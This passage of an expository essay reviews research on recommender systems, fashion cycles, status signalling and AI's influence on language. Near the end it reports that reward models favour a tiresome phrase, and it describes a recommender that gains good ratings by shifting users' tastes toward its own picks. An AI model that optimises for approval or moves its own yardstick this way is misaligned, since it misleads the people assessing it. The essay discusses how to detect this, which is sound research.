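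These experiments also do not show a lasting change in what people want. Someone who expects a four-star joke may enjoy it more, or may doubt their own lukewarm reaction. Either way, they may forget it by the next day. Adomavicius and colleagues say little research has tested how long the effect lasts.

### Do recommendations make choices more varied?

A change in taste might also show up in the variety of things people choose. Each person's choices can become more varied while the group's become less varied. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, gives the example of four people who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all of them to consume A and B, each person consumes two items instead of one, but the group as a whole consumes two different items instead of four.

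Field experiments have given conflicting results on whether recommendations reduce the variety of what each person chooses. According to Holtz and colleagues, Lee and Hosanagar found in 2019 that introducing a recommender left each person's variety unchanged or higher but reduced variety across all customers. Claussen and colleagues found the same year that personalisation reduced each person's variety, even in parts of a website that weren't personalised.

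Holtz and colleagues ran an experiment with 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app showed each of them ten "Podcasts to Try". One group got suggestions based on their music listening, and the other got the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. The personalised suggestions led people to play 29% more podcasts. They also narrowed the range of categories each person listened to and made different people's listening less alike.

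Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each experiment used for comparison. In Spotify's control group, everyone of the same age group, gender and country saw the same popular podcasts, so personal suggestions made people's choices differ more from one another. A recommender that replaces people's own browsing could make their choices more alike. The researchers also point to differences in algorithms and measures of variety.

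In an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found that better recommendations moved viewing away from a few very popular titles and towards a larger number of moderately popular ones. The most obscure titles remained hard to recommend because few people had watched them. These experiments all measured what people played or bought, not what they wanted.

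### Two years of simulated shopping

Most field experiments are short, so researchers use simulations to study what happens after many rounds of retraining. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, then simulated two years of choices, retraining the recommender every month. They tested eight recommenders and varied how often users picked from the recommendations, from never to always.

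The researchers measured the variety of each person's choices by the Gini coefficient, which is higher when a few favourites dominate. Over the two years, the coefficient rose steadily in every group, meaning that choices became less varied. When the groups were compared only at the end of the period, recommendations seemed to increase variety, because users who relied more on them generally had lower coefficients, especially on Last.fm.

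Both findings can be true. Suppose the coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.60 for people who rarely follow recommendations, and from 0.40 to 0.50 for people who usually do. A test at the end would show more varied habits among people who usually follow recommendations, although both groups have become less varied.

Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation doesn't establish their conclusion that the apparent gain in variety is an illusion. They report that variety fell at every level of reliance on recommendations they tested, including zero. Recommendations can't have caused the fall among users who never followed any. A more likely cause is the rule for users' own choices, which took 40% of the options from a user's past favourites and another 40% from the most popular items. Comparing groups at the same date is a fairer way to isolate the effect of recommendations, and in that comparison recommendations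 mostly increased individual variety.

The Gini coefficient is also a poor guide to whether people are exploring. Someone who has played two artists five times each has a coefficient of 0. If they then try three new artists once each, it rises to 0.37, as if their taste had narrowed. Barlacchi and colleagues notice the reverse problem on Last.fm, where one recommender lowered the coefficient mainly by spreading people's plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

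Their results for variety across all users depended heavily on the market. With the Amazon data, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient of total purchases from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody did. Three recommenders more than doubled the overlap between different customers' purchases. With the Last.fm data, overlap rose by 15% at most, and one simple recommender that suggests items similar to past choices increased variety for individuals and overall. The shoppers in these results were simulated, and the Netflix experiment shows that a real recommender can spread demand more widely.

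### When the recommendations stop

The Spotify experiment suggests that recommendations mostly changed what people saw and chose rather than their tastes, because the differences between the groups quickly disappeared once it ended. During the experiment, people's listening also changed in parts of the app that showed no experimental suggestions. This doesn't necessarily reflect a new taste, since someone who discovers a podcast through a suggestion may well play the next episode from their own library.

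The experiment lasted only two weeks, though, and the suggestions disappeared as soon as a person played or followed any podcast. Years of recommendations might still change what people like.

Samsun Knight, an economist and novelist, argues that this slower process matters most. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight summarises a mathematical model published in 2026. Its listeners have to hear an unfamiliar style several times before they enjoy it, but they tire of it if they hear it too much. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, by contrast, people only grow fonder of whatever they already like.

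Suppose 10% of listeners enjoy a new genre at first, 50% would enjoy it after ten hearings, and only 15% after a hundred. A company that tests the genre for three hearings will drop it, and one that plays it constantly will conclude that listeners have stopped liking it, when they only need a rest from it. Knight's model includes a recommender that attributes the effects of familiarity to the quality of the music. Its predictions can become extremely accurate as long as it keeps behaving the same way, because they include the boredom that its own recommendations cause. Another recommender in the model accounts for familiarity but plans only for the short term, so it also tries too few new things.

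In this model, a moderate amount of error makes listeners better off. Mistaken recommendations give listeners a break from overplayed music and time to start liking unfamiliar music. Too much error makes listeners worse off, because the recommender no longer uses its information about them. The benefit depends on the recommender being short-sighted or wrong about familiarity, so a company could also achieve it by deliberately recommending unfamiliar music for longer.

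*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Knight tested the model with 1,000 simulated trials and no human participants. Knight's main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in 1973 and took about two decades to become the best-selling genre in the United States. Knight suggests that a modern recommender would have tested it on fans of disco and funk, found little interest and stopped promoting it. But black radio stations also largely avoided hip-hop for years, and it survived because people could hear it elsewhere. The simulated recommender controls everything its listeners hear, whereas real listeners also hear music through friends, at parties and in films.

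A direct test would have to follow listeners for years, which Dolan notes is impractical for most companies. Dolan suggests looking at old streaming records to see whether people began to tire of styles faster after personalised recommendations arrived. If they did, recommendations might not be the only cause, since streaming services also gave people far more music to choose from.

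## Why popularity can destroy value in fashion and status goods

Popularity can put people off clothes, slang and first names, at least beyond a certain point, whereas in the Music Lab a high download count drew more people to a song. People can go off a coat they have never worn because others they don't want to be associated with have started wearing it, while a listener who tires of a song may simply have heard it too many times.

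### Joining some people and avoiding others

The classic explanation is the German sociologist Georg Simmel's argument in *Fashion* (1904) that a fashion satisfies two opposed wishes, to belong to a group and to stand apart from other people. A new style lets members of the upper classes look like one another and unlike everyone else. Other people copy it, which is easy with clothes because anyone with enough money can buy them. The style then no longer separates the classes, so the upper classes adopt a new one.

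Simmel thinks a fashion needs both the wish to fit in and the wish to stand out. Florence is said to have had no prevailing fashion in men's clothes around 1390, because every man dressed in his own way. Venetian nobles had none either, because the law made them wear black so that commoners wouldn't notice how few nobles there were. These anecdotes illustrate the theory but don't test it.

On this account, being in fashion depends on acceptance in an odd way. Some people have to take up a style before it can be a fashion, but once everybody has, we stop calling it one. Usefulness is different, since an umbrella keeps the rain off however many other people own one.

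The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu extended the idea from clothes to taste in general. Using surveys from the 1960s, he argued in *Distinction* (1979) that people's preferences in music, food and pictures reflect their upbringing and education, and mark their social position. These preferences are harder to copy than a coat, because a person also has to know what to say about the music. *A Bourdieusian Latent Class Analysis of Cultural, Arts, Heritage and Sports Activities* describes doubts about how well his account fits other countries and later decades. Some critics say it leaves people too little choice in what they like. Others argue that tastes have spread more evenly across society now that people can learn about culture outside school. If so, an AI system that explains opera or tailoring to anyone who asks might weaken these markers further.

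### A designer who sells to everyone in turn

The economist Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a mathematical model of fashion in *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (1993; journal version 1995). In the model, people want to meet others of a "high type", such as the wealthy, and use clothes to recognise them. The model does not depend on people getting bored with designs.

Suppose a town has 20 rich people and 80 others. A designer launches a coat at a price that only the rich think worth paying, so anyone wearing it must be rich. Because coats last, once all 20 have one, the designer can sell more only by cutting the price. If 30 other people then buy it, the chance that a wearer is rich falls to 20/50, or 40%. When everyone owns the coat, the chance is 20%, the same as for a random person in the town. The rich will now pay for a new design, and the cycle starts again. In Pesendorfer's model,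 this happens at regular intervals, whenever enough people own the old design to make a new one profitable.

In the model, fashions can change less often and prices can stay higher when several designers compete than under a monopoly.

Coelho, Klein and McClure (2004), in *Fashion Cycles in Economics*, complain that Pesendorfer's model is too far from the facts and that it isn't clear what it is meant to explain. Pesendorfer replied by restating the mechanism, in which price cuts gradually destroy a design's value as a signal. This mechanism could cause fashion cycles, but a model's consistency can't show that it usually does. Many fashions start among people with little money, and teenagers drop slang when their parents, who are usually richer, pick it up.

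In a model called *Chunky Shoes* (2013), which leaves out wealth and prices, people differ in how much they want to blend in or stand out. Those who most want to stand out adopt a new style first, which makes it common enough to attract people who are a little more conformist, and so on. The style can keep cycling in and out of favour if people also have personal preferences between styles.

### Wristbands in two dormitories

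In *Who Drives Divergence* (2008), Jonah Berger and Chip Heath tested whether people abandon something because of who else has it. Research assistants went door to door in a Stanford dormitory and sold 38 students yellow Livestrong wristbands, which supported a cancer charity, for a small donation. The same evening they sold 38 more in a control dormitory across campus. A week later they sold 36 in a dormitory next door to the first, to students who took part in extra academic activities and had a reputation as "geeks". The two neighbouring dormitories shared a dining hall.

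Before and after the "geeks" got their wristbands, other assistants asked students in the first and control dormitories whether they had worn one in the past two days. The question was part of a survey that seemed unrelated. The number of wearers fell by 32% in the first dormitory, next door to the "geeks", and by 6% in the control dormitory. Students in both had owned the wristbands for the same length of time, so boredom should have affected them equally.

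The result is weaker than the percentages suggest. They are consistent with six of 19 wearers giving up the wristband in one dormitory and one of 17 in the other, and these counts also reproduce the published test statistic. Berger and Heath report p = 0.05, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.09. The students may also have stopped because wristbands had become common, regardless of who wore them.

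A further experiment helps to separate these explanations. Berger and Heath had 76 undergraduates read newspaper-style articles, one of which said that either graduate students or undergraduates ate the most junk food on campus. In what seemed to be another study, the participants then chose between pairs of products, such as an apple and a brownie. When other participants could see their choices, those who had read about graduate students chose less junk food than those who had read about undergraduates. When they chose in private, there was no detectable difference. This suggests that they cared about what others would think of them, though the evidence for a difference between public and private choices was again borderline (p = 0.05).

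Students in the first dormitory felt neutral about the "geeks" on average but saw them as unlike themselves. In a separate survey of 15 social groups, students thought being mistaken for a member of a group would hurt their chances of making friends or finding a partner more if the group was unlike them. How much they liked the group mattered less. This would explain why teenagers can love their parents but not want to talk like them.

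How much popularity puts people off depends on the product. In *Where Consumers Diverge From Others* (2007), Berger and Heath found that people were more likely to avoid the majority's choice in music or hairstyles than in backpacks or stereos. Even with products they use to express their identity, people copy groups they belong to or hope to join, according to *When Does Social Influence Attract versus Repel*. A developer therefore can't just subtract points from every popular item, because a forecaster needs to know who has adopted a style as well as how many people have.

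### What first names can show

First names are a good test of these theories. They cost nothing, so price cuts can't explain why they go out of fashion, and official records cover almost everyone. Berger and Gaël Le Mens analysed more than a century of French and American records in 2009 and found that names that became popular faster also declined faster. Expectant parents were wary of names that had recently become popular quickly, apparently because they thought such names would be fads. Rackowitz, Veseli and Clement (2023), in *Preventing Cultural Tastes from Losing Popularity*, report that clothing brands that catch on faster are also abandoned faster.

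But baby names can rise and fall fast even if nobody is avoiding fads. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) models a name as an infection that spreads with a delay and leaves a memory. The model produces rises and falls of similar speed without any extra assumption about parents' motives. Parents' wariness of fads is therefore better evidence for signalling than the shape of the popularity curves.

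Alex Bentley and colleagues offered an even simpler explanation, random drift. Suppose each couple copies the name of a randomly chosen baby, and a few couples invent new names. Some names will become common by luck alone. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* reports that Bentley's group compared such models with data on names, dog breeds and song charts, and concluded that drift was important, without ruling out other causes. Critics replied that other processes can produce the same mixture of common and rare names.

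Changes over time are a harder test for drift, or random copying. If 10,000 out of a million babies have a name and the next year's parents copy at random, the number will typically change by about 100, or 1%. Over ten years, the typical change is about 3%. Pure drift could greatly change how common a rare name is, but it would almost never double the number of babies with a common name in a decade.

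Newberry and Plotkin's *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (2021) examines how a baby name's growth depends on how common it already is. In American records, rare names tended to become more common and common names less so. Drift alone would be very unlikely to produce this pattern (p < 0.0001). Sherburne's *What's in a Name* notes that the same pattern appeared in France, Norway and the Netherlands.

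British parents seem to want rare names too. *Network analysis of the social and demographic influences on name choice* found that about 4% of the names in two decades of official records appeared in only one year, including Abbiegayle in 1998 and Abygayle in 2000. But parents may want a rare name for reasons unrelated to status, such as not wanting their daughter to share her name with several classmates.

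The sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued in *A Matter of Taste* (2000) that fashions also have their own momentum. Once skirts have been getting shorter for some years, a slightly longer skirt looks old-fashioned, so designers keep shortening them until they can go no further. Kessler and colleagues' finding that outside events rarely affect how a name's popularity changes fits this view. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (2012) suggests another internal cause, that people copy preferences as well as things. In its model, people who copy a style without also copying the preference for it give it up more easily.

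People can easily overestimate momentum, however. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, followed 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* archive after 1989. Only about 3% reached ten mentions in a year. Researchers who study only past successes are selecting things that kept rising for a while, so one rise will seem to lead to another even if it doesn't. A trend forecaster trained on famous trends would have the same bias and would predict too much growth after a small rise in sales.

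### Forecasts that people try to escape

If people avoid what is popular, a public forecast can prove itself wrong. Suppose an app announces what share of people will wear wide trousers next season, and people react as follows:

share who wear them = 0.88 − 1.2 × predicted share

If the app predicts that 50% of people will wear the trousers, only 28% do (0.88 − 1.2 × 0.5). The developers retrain the app on that result and it predicts 28%, so the trousers look unusual and 54% of people wear them. The next forecast is 54%, and 23% wear them. In the two rounds after that, 61% and then 15% wear them. A forecast of 40% would have been right, since 0.88 − 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.4, but each retraining puts the forecast on the other side of 40% and 1.2 times as far away. Eventually the share of people wearing the trousers alternates between 88% and zero.

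An app that starts at 40% stays there, but one that starts anywhere else never reaches 40%. The public would seem fickle to the developers, even though the rule behind people's choices never changed. If the strength of people's reactions were 0.5 instead of 1.2, the swings would die out.

The developers could solve the problem by adjusting the forecast in smaller steps. If they set each new forecast halfway between the last forecast and the last result, it goes from 50% to 39% and then to 40.1%. In practice they would have to find out how strongly people react, which might change from season to season. The figure of 1.2 is invented. Most people never read a trend forecast, but an app that labels clothes "trending" is publishing one to all its users.

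Even the correct forecast wouldn't please everyone, because someone who chose wide trousers to look unusual would find 40% of the population wearing them too.

### How nonconformists end up alike

People can produce similar swings without a forecaster. *The hipster effect* (Touboul, 2014) describes a population choosing between two styles, such as having a beard or being clean-shaven. "Mainstream" people tend to switch to whichever style seems more common, and "hipsters" tend to switch away from it. Everyone reacts to how others looked some time ago, because news of a trend takes time to spread.

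If z is the lead of beards over clean-shaven faces, from −1 to 1, it changes in a large population at the rate

dz/dt = −2[z(t) + (2q − 1) tanh(βJ z(t − τ))]

Here q is the share of hipsters, τ is the delay, J is how much people attend to one another, and β is higher when their decisions are less random. The tanh function keeps the reaction within limits.

When hipsters are in the majority and there is no delay, they correct any imbalance at once, and the population stays evenly mixed. If there is a delay and beards become slightly more common by chance, the hipsters notice late and start shaving. They keep shaving after beards have become rare, because they are still reacting to the old majority. Eventually they notice that nearly everyone is clean-shaven, and they all grow beards.

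Touboul calculates how long the delay must be for this to happen. If λ = (2q − 1)βJ is greater than 1, the even mixture breaks down when the delay exceeds

(π − arctan √(λ² − 1)) / (2√(λ² − 1))

For λ = 2, the critical delay is 2.09/3.46, or about 0.6. In an evenly mixed population, each person changes style once per unit of time on average, so this delay is about 60% of the average time between one person's changes.

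When mainstream people are in the majority, hipsters can end up alike even if they react to trends without delay. If randomness is low enough, the mainstream settles on one style and most hipsters choose the other. Simmel had noticed the same thing about people who make a point of ignoring fashion, and described their behaviour as imitation "under an inverse sign". *Hipsters on Networks* (2017) studies how a small group of hipsters who react to trends with a delay can spread an anti-establishment choice to a majority of a social network.

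Conformity is much more likely when there are only two styles. With twenty, people avoiding the most popular one could spread out among the other nineteen, but they would still end up alike if they all took the same advice about which to choose.

### What an AI stylist can promise

An AI stylist could advise people on how to avoid what is popular, but its advice may lag behind current fashion. A model trained on last year's pictures of clothes will steer people away from last year's fashion. Updating it more often should help if real shoppers behave even roughly like the hipsters in Touboul's mathematical model.

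Forecasting systems are usually tested on past data, which can't show what would happen if millions of shoppers saw the forecasts. In an early example from 2017, Ziad Al-Halah, Rainer Stiefelhagen and Kristen Grauman trained a system to find styles in pictures of clothes sold on Amazon and forecast how popular each style would be. They tested it on past sales, which were over before anyone could react to the forecasts. Such a test is suitable for a manufacturer that uses the forecasts privately to decide how much cloth to order.

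Advice on how to stand out can also fail because too many people follow it. Suppose 20 of a stylist's 1,000 customers wear berets, and the stylist tells everyone that a beret would make them stand out. If another 300 customers start wearing one, the share rises from 2% to 32%. Each recommendation was reasonable given what people were wearing at the time, but together they made berets too common to stand out.

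The stylist could do better by planning for all its customers at once. With 50 kinds of hat and 20 customers for each, everyone could wear something that only 2% of the others wear. Everyone can be unusual if there are enough styles that people like, but a customer who is paying to be more unusual than the others can get that only if they are less unusual by comparison. A system that ranks clothes by predicted approval, one customer at a time, doesn't account for how many people will wear each style or for this conflict between customers.

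Clothes that show membership of a group are harder still to recommend. The Stanford students were happy to share a wristband with their friends, but perhaps not with the dormitory next door. A stylist serving both dormitories would have to steer some students away from a wristband they would enjoy in order to protect its value to the others. Doing that secretly would be hard to justify, and the students might be offended if they found out.

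Competing AI stylists might not add much variety either, because different chatbots can give very similar answers. People might also start to avoid a look because they associate it with AI, as some readers avoid prose that sounds AI-written.

### Jokes wear out differently

A joke can also lose its value by becoming popular, but usually because the listener has heard it before. The grandparents groan at the doctor's "Next!", but their grandchildren can still laugh at it, even though millions of other people know the joke. A coat can lose its appeal even for someone who has just bought it, because so many other people are wearing it.

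Repetition doesn't always spoil things. Simmel observes that children ask for a story they have heard twenty times and object if the teller changes a detail. Familiarity can also set people's standards. According to *About the Need for a More Adequate Way to Get an Understanding*, people are so used to the yellowed varnish on the Louvre's *Mona Lisa* that they typically dislike the Prado's more colourful version from Leonardo's studio, although its colours are closer to how Leonardo painted.

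Some humour behaves like fashion. A catchphrase or an in-joke shows that a person belongs to a group, and the group may drop it when outsiders start using it, even if members aren't tired of it. Berger and Heath give the example of athletes who abandon catchphrases once "geeks" pick them up.

To avoid telling people stale jokes, an AI comedy app mainly needs to know what each listener has already heard. A system that recommends catchphrases or coats also needs to know which other people are using the same item, and who is about to start because the system recommended it to them too.

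## Whether AI output is already changing shared standards

An AI stylist that puts hundreds of people in berets changes what they wear, but not necessarily what they think looks good. Evidence that AI is changing a shared standard could include changes in what people produce, such as the words they use, in how they judge the same work, or in an institution's rules about what is correct or what may compete for a prize. Changes in what people produce are the easiest to study, because researchers can count words in old texts but can't go back and ask readers in 2019 what they thought of a story.

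### When a habit becomes a norm

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) distinguishes a regularity, a recurring pattern in how people use language, from a norm, a pattern people treat as right. It gives three signs that a pattern has become a norm: people correct departures from it, expect one another to follow it, and write it into style guides, templates or marking schemes.

Liapis and Panagopoulos found no systematic evidence yet that wording from AI has become a norm. If teachers often use a chatbot's phrases to describe a good essay, that is only a regularity. It becomes a norm once the phrases are in the marking scheme, pupils expect teachers to apply them, and a pupil who writes differently loses marks, even if nobody knows that the phrases came from a machine.

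They also say that researchers must compare any change with what would have happened without AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) shows why, using 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. Authors' use of the passive voice almost halved and their references to themselves roughly doubled, but most of the paper's measures were already changing slowly before chatbots arrived. Someone who compared only 2019 with 2026 could easily attribute a much older trend to AI.

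### From chatbots into speech

Writers can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them, so unscripted speech is better evidence of people's own habits. For *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024, since revised and enlarged), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, using a program to exclude episodes that sounded scripted.

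The study compared the use of each word that ChatGPT favours with a baseline built from words that it neither favours nor avoids, and whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the baseline implies that 100 episodes should contain "delve" and 144 do, its use is 44% higher than expected. Science and technology podcasts showed that increase 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while sports podcasts showed a small fall.

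Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out earlier, they found no such rise, so an existing fashion for these words is unlikely to explain the increase.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but less certain pattern in 17 podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common. On average their use rose by about 23%, compared with 3% for synonyms. But only five of the increases were statistically significant, and "delve" wasn't among them. Although the researchers used equal numbers of earlier and later episodes from each podcast, the share of words from Lex Fridman's podcast rose from about 21% to 31%, so its guests' habits counted for more in the later period.

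Yakura and colleagues also tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used a particular word for each object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

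People copy human conversation partners to a similar extent, so the experiment doesn't suggest that chatbots influence speech more than people do. Chatbots may still have more influence on a language than any one person, because a few models talk to hundreds of millions of people. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show whether people keep using a borrowed word for months. Podcast guests may also have picked up "delve" from AI-edited articles or from one another.

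### Larger changes in writing

Changes in writing are larger than changes in speech, but they are weaker evidence about people's habits. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that "underscore" had become about 21 times as common in scientific papers, while it became less common in the podcasts Yakura and colleagues studied. AI probably put the word into the papers, and the researchers left it in.

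The em dash has spread too. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) measured the share of medical preprints with at least one in the discussion section. It was 4.4% in 2023, 8.0% in 2024, 20.3% in 2025 and 20.9% in the first four months of 2026. Dashes hardly increased in the acknowledgements, which suggests that the cause wasn't software that converts hyphens throughout a document. In 2025, 32% of the papers whose authors declared using AI contained a dash, compared with 20% of the others. Most papers with declared AI use had none, so the dash is a poor test of whether any single paper was written with AI.

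A second study, *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026), examined 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. The rate of dashes without spaces around them was nearly flat for four years, then almost doubled in 2025. It also nearly doubled in 224 offices that issued releases every year, so the arrival of new offices can't explain the change. However, offices may have hired different writers after the 2024 election, which could explain it. The study failed one of its own checks because too many releases still contained a dash from the standard heading, but leaving out the opening of every release barely changed the result.

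Similar changes have appeared in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. Words that AI favours became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their use rose 15% on average, while use of comparison words fell 4.5%.

The Pew Research Center found that dashes across the web rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. AI may have written some of those pages entirely, so this count could double without any person changing how they write. Better AI detectors can't have caused any of these increases, because the researchers only counted words and punctuation marks.

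### Better stories that resemble one another

AI can also change what a group of writers produces by giving them all similar ideas. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that people given access to AI-generated ideas wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more alike. Using AI this way would help an editor who needs one story but might make a whole collection boring to read.

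Liapis and Panagopoulos list several related findings. In 2024, Padmakumar and He found that writing with a model trained to follow instructions made different people's texts more alike, and another team found that people who used ChatGPT to brainstorm had less distinct ideas. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. These experiments used different tasks from the story experiment, so they support the general pattern but do not replicate that experiment. The 2024 results also come from older models, so they are weak evidence of how much variety a current model would produce.

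People in these experiments wrote with AI's help, so their texts may have become more alike because they contained similar suggestions, especially since even different chatbots tend to give similar answers. This doesn't show that the writers changed their minds about what makes a good story. Better evidence of a new standard would be stories that stayed alike after the writers went back to writing alone.

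### Avoiding words that sound like AI

People may stop using a word once they learn that chatbots use it often. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, studied 1.29 million abstracts posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2018 to 2024. Use of "delve", "intricate" and several similar words began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had identified them as signs of ChatGPT. Use of "significant", another word common in ChatGPT's writing, kept rising. It is an ordinary word in a scientific abstract, so it probably arouses less suspicion. Authors seem to have carried on using AI while removing the words most likely to reveal it.

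Another team suggested that the decline came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that it started too early for GPT-4o to have caused it. A change of model may have contributed later, since Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models.

After its rise, "delve" fell to 35% below its expected level in the general sample of podcasts (95% confidence interval 7% to 57% below). No longer seeing the word in chatbots' answers would not obviously explain such a large fall. Speakers may have dropped it because of who else was using it, like the students who gave up their wristbands. But the expected level is less certain so long after 2022, and other words that chatbots favour, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than expected.

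Recruiters and LinkedIn users were treating em dashes as a sign of AI by late 2024, and the nickname "ChatGPT hyphen" appeared in March 2025, according to *Who will speak for the em dash?* (Crick, 2026). But dashes in medical preprints were most common later, in the third quarter of 2025, when 23.5% of discussion sections had one. Some authors may have been deleting them while a larger number started using AI.

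People who edit AI drafts to match their own style still leave much of the AI's style in place. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants removed only 23% of the 254 dashes in such drafts and seldom removed words associated with AI.

If dashes become rarer, AI models may be the cause. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses them 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. Other habits have survived or grown. Druck found that GPT-6 Astra explains what things aren't roughly 12 times as often as human writers do.

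### A common phrase that annoys readers

The phrase "rather than" was about seven times as common in research papers on language processing in 2026 as in 2019. Its frequency rose from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also had AI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones from 2019. GPT-6 used the phrase about twice per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 times in the originals, while the older GPT-4o used it no more than the human authors had. Recent models are therefore a plausible source of the increase.

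Two of the researchers then read 1,000 examples without knowing which year each came from. They found 11.5% and 8.3% of the 2026 examples annoying, but only 1.6% and none of those from 2019. They rarely agreed on which examples were annoying. Still, a typical 2026 paper uses the phrase six times, so the chance that at least one use annoys the first reader is

1 − (1 − 0.115)⁶ = 52%

Both readers had expected the newer examples to annoy them more. Hiding the year made it harder for this expectation to affect their answers, but the readers may still have recognised recent papers by their style.

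Zamaraeva and colleagues found that human raters and reward models favour the phrase. They suggest that the phrase makes an answer seem careful, and that raters who see one answer at a time don't notice how tiresome it becomes with repetition. If so, training on predicted approval has spread a phrase that many readers dislike.

Authors kept the phrase when they revised their papers, and it was slightly more common in the latest versions than in the first. Yet some reviewers had started to complain about it. Using the phrase is a regular habit, but it lacks the approval that would make it a norm, and the complaints are, if anything, an early sign of a norm against it.

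### Have people's verdicts changed?

The two readers objected to almost none of the examples from 2019, so they hadn't turned against "rather than" altogether. Repeated exposure may have made one of them less tolerant. That reader found 11.5% of the 2026 examples annoying in the main test and 17.9% in a later one, which the researchers suspect reflects growing sensitivity. But the other reader's figure fell from 8.3% to 5.0%, and the later test used different examples.

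The picture-guessing game gives slight evidence of an effect in the opposite direction. When participants had to choose between two words for the same object, 63% of the time they chose the one the chatbot had used. This shows a preference between two acceptable words a few minutes after hearing one of them, which is much less than a change in taste.

None of these studies tested whether seeing AI pictures, hearing AI music or reading AI stories changes what people like later. The effect could go either way. People often like what is familiar, so someone who sees thousands of glossy AI portraits may come to find ordinary ones dull. Or they may get so tired of gloss that they begin to dislike it in human work as well. The writers who doubted their own criteria did so after learning that they had preferred AI passages, which doesn't show that reading those passages changed their taste.

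### How a field can respond

A music chart, prize or magazine can admit AI work on the same terms as human work, label it or exclude it, and the choice affects what success means. A chart that counts plays measures what people listen to if it admits AI songs, but only which human-made songs they listen to if it excludes them, even though nobody's opinion of any song has changed. Labelling keeps AI songs in the count but may make them less popular, since people often rate a work lower when they know AI made it.

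Labels and bans also depend on knowing how someone made a work. In 2024, only 1.2% of the medical preprints in Czuma's study included a declaration of AI use. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that AI had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published that year. The two figures cover different papers, but the gap suggests that voluntary declarations miss most AI use.

When people lack reliable information about whether AI was used, they rely on suspicion. In May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI because of a dash in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner, according to Drucker's *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (2026). The post also said that something "isn't just" one thing before saying what else it was, so the dash may not have been the only clue. The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) reports that some people also alleged that year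 that AI had written a winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The judges had praised the story's "quiet authority", and the Commonwealth Foundation denied the allegation. The accusers treated AI authorship as a reason to question the award, even though it would not change the words the judges had praised.

Suppose a prize rewards polished prose and a convincing voice, and AI systems learn to produce both. The organisers could admit only human writers and keep the same standard for a good story. Or they could change the standard, for example by giving less weight to polish and more to first-hand observation.

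It is sometimes reasonable to change the criteria after a machine has met them, even though it can look like cheating. Judges may have valued polish partly because it showed that a writer had taken care, which it no longer does once anyone can get it from a chatbot in seconds. But the new criterion should apply to people as well. If a contest's organisers say that first-hand observation matters but still give the prize to a human writer who invented everything, their real objection is to the machine.

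## How to test a system that can move its own standard

The organisers of a prize know when they have changed their criteria, but an app that recommends jokes to a million people could change what they find funny without anyone deciding that it should. It could then get good ratings because its users had come to like whatever it recommends. Researchers have most of the methods they need to detect this, but they have to combine them and settle the details of the test before they see any results.

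Suppose the developers of a comedy app notice in January that some users enjoy shaggy-dog stories (long, rambling jokes with deliberately feeble endings). They say the app can predict how popular these stories will be in June. If the stories are popular in June, the app may have either spotted a trend or created it.

### Name the audience and the date

Nobody can disprove a claim that people will find something funny until someone specifies which people and when. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that standards of appropriate behaviour depend on context and change over time, so a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service one. What audiences find funny varies at least as much. The developers might specify adults in Britain who see live comedy at least twice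 a year, listening alone through headphones in the second week of June. They also have to choose a response to measure, such as laughing, listening to the end or sharing the story.

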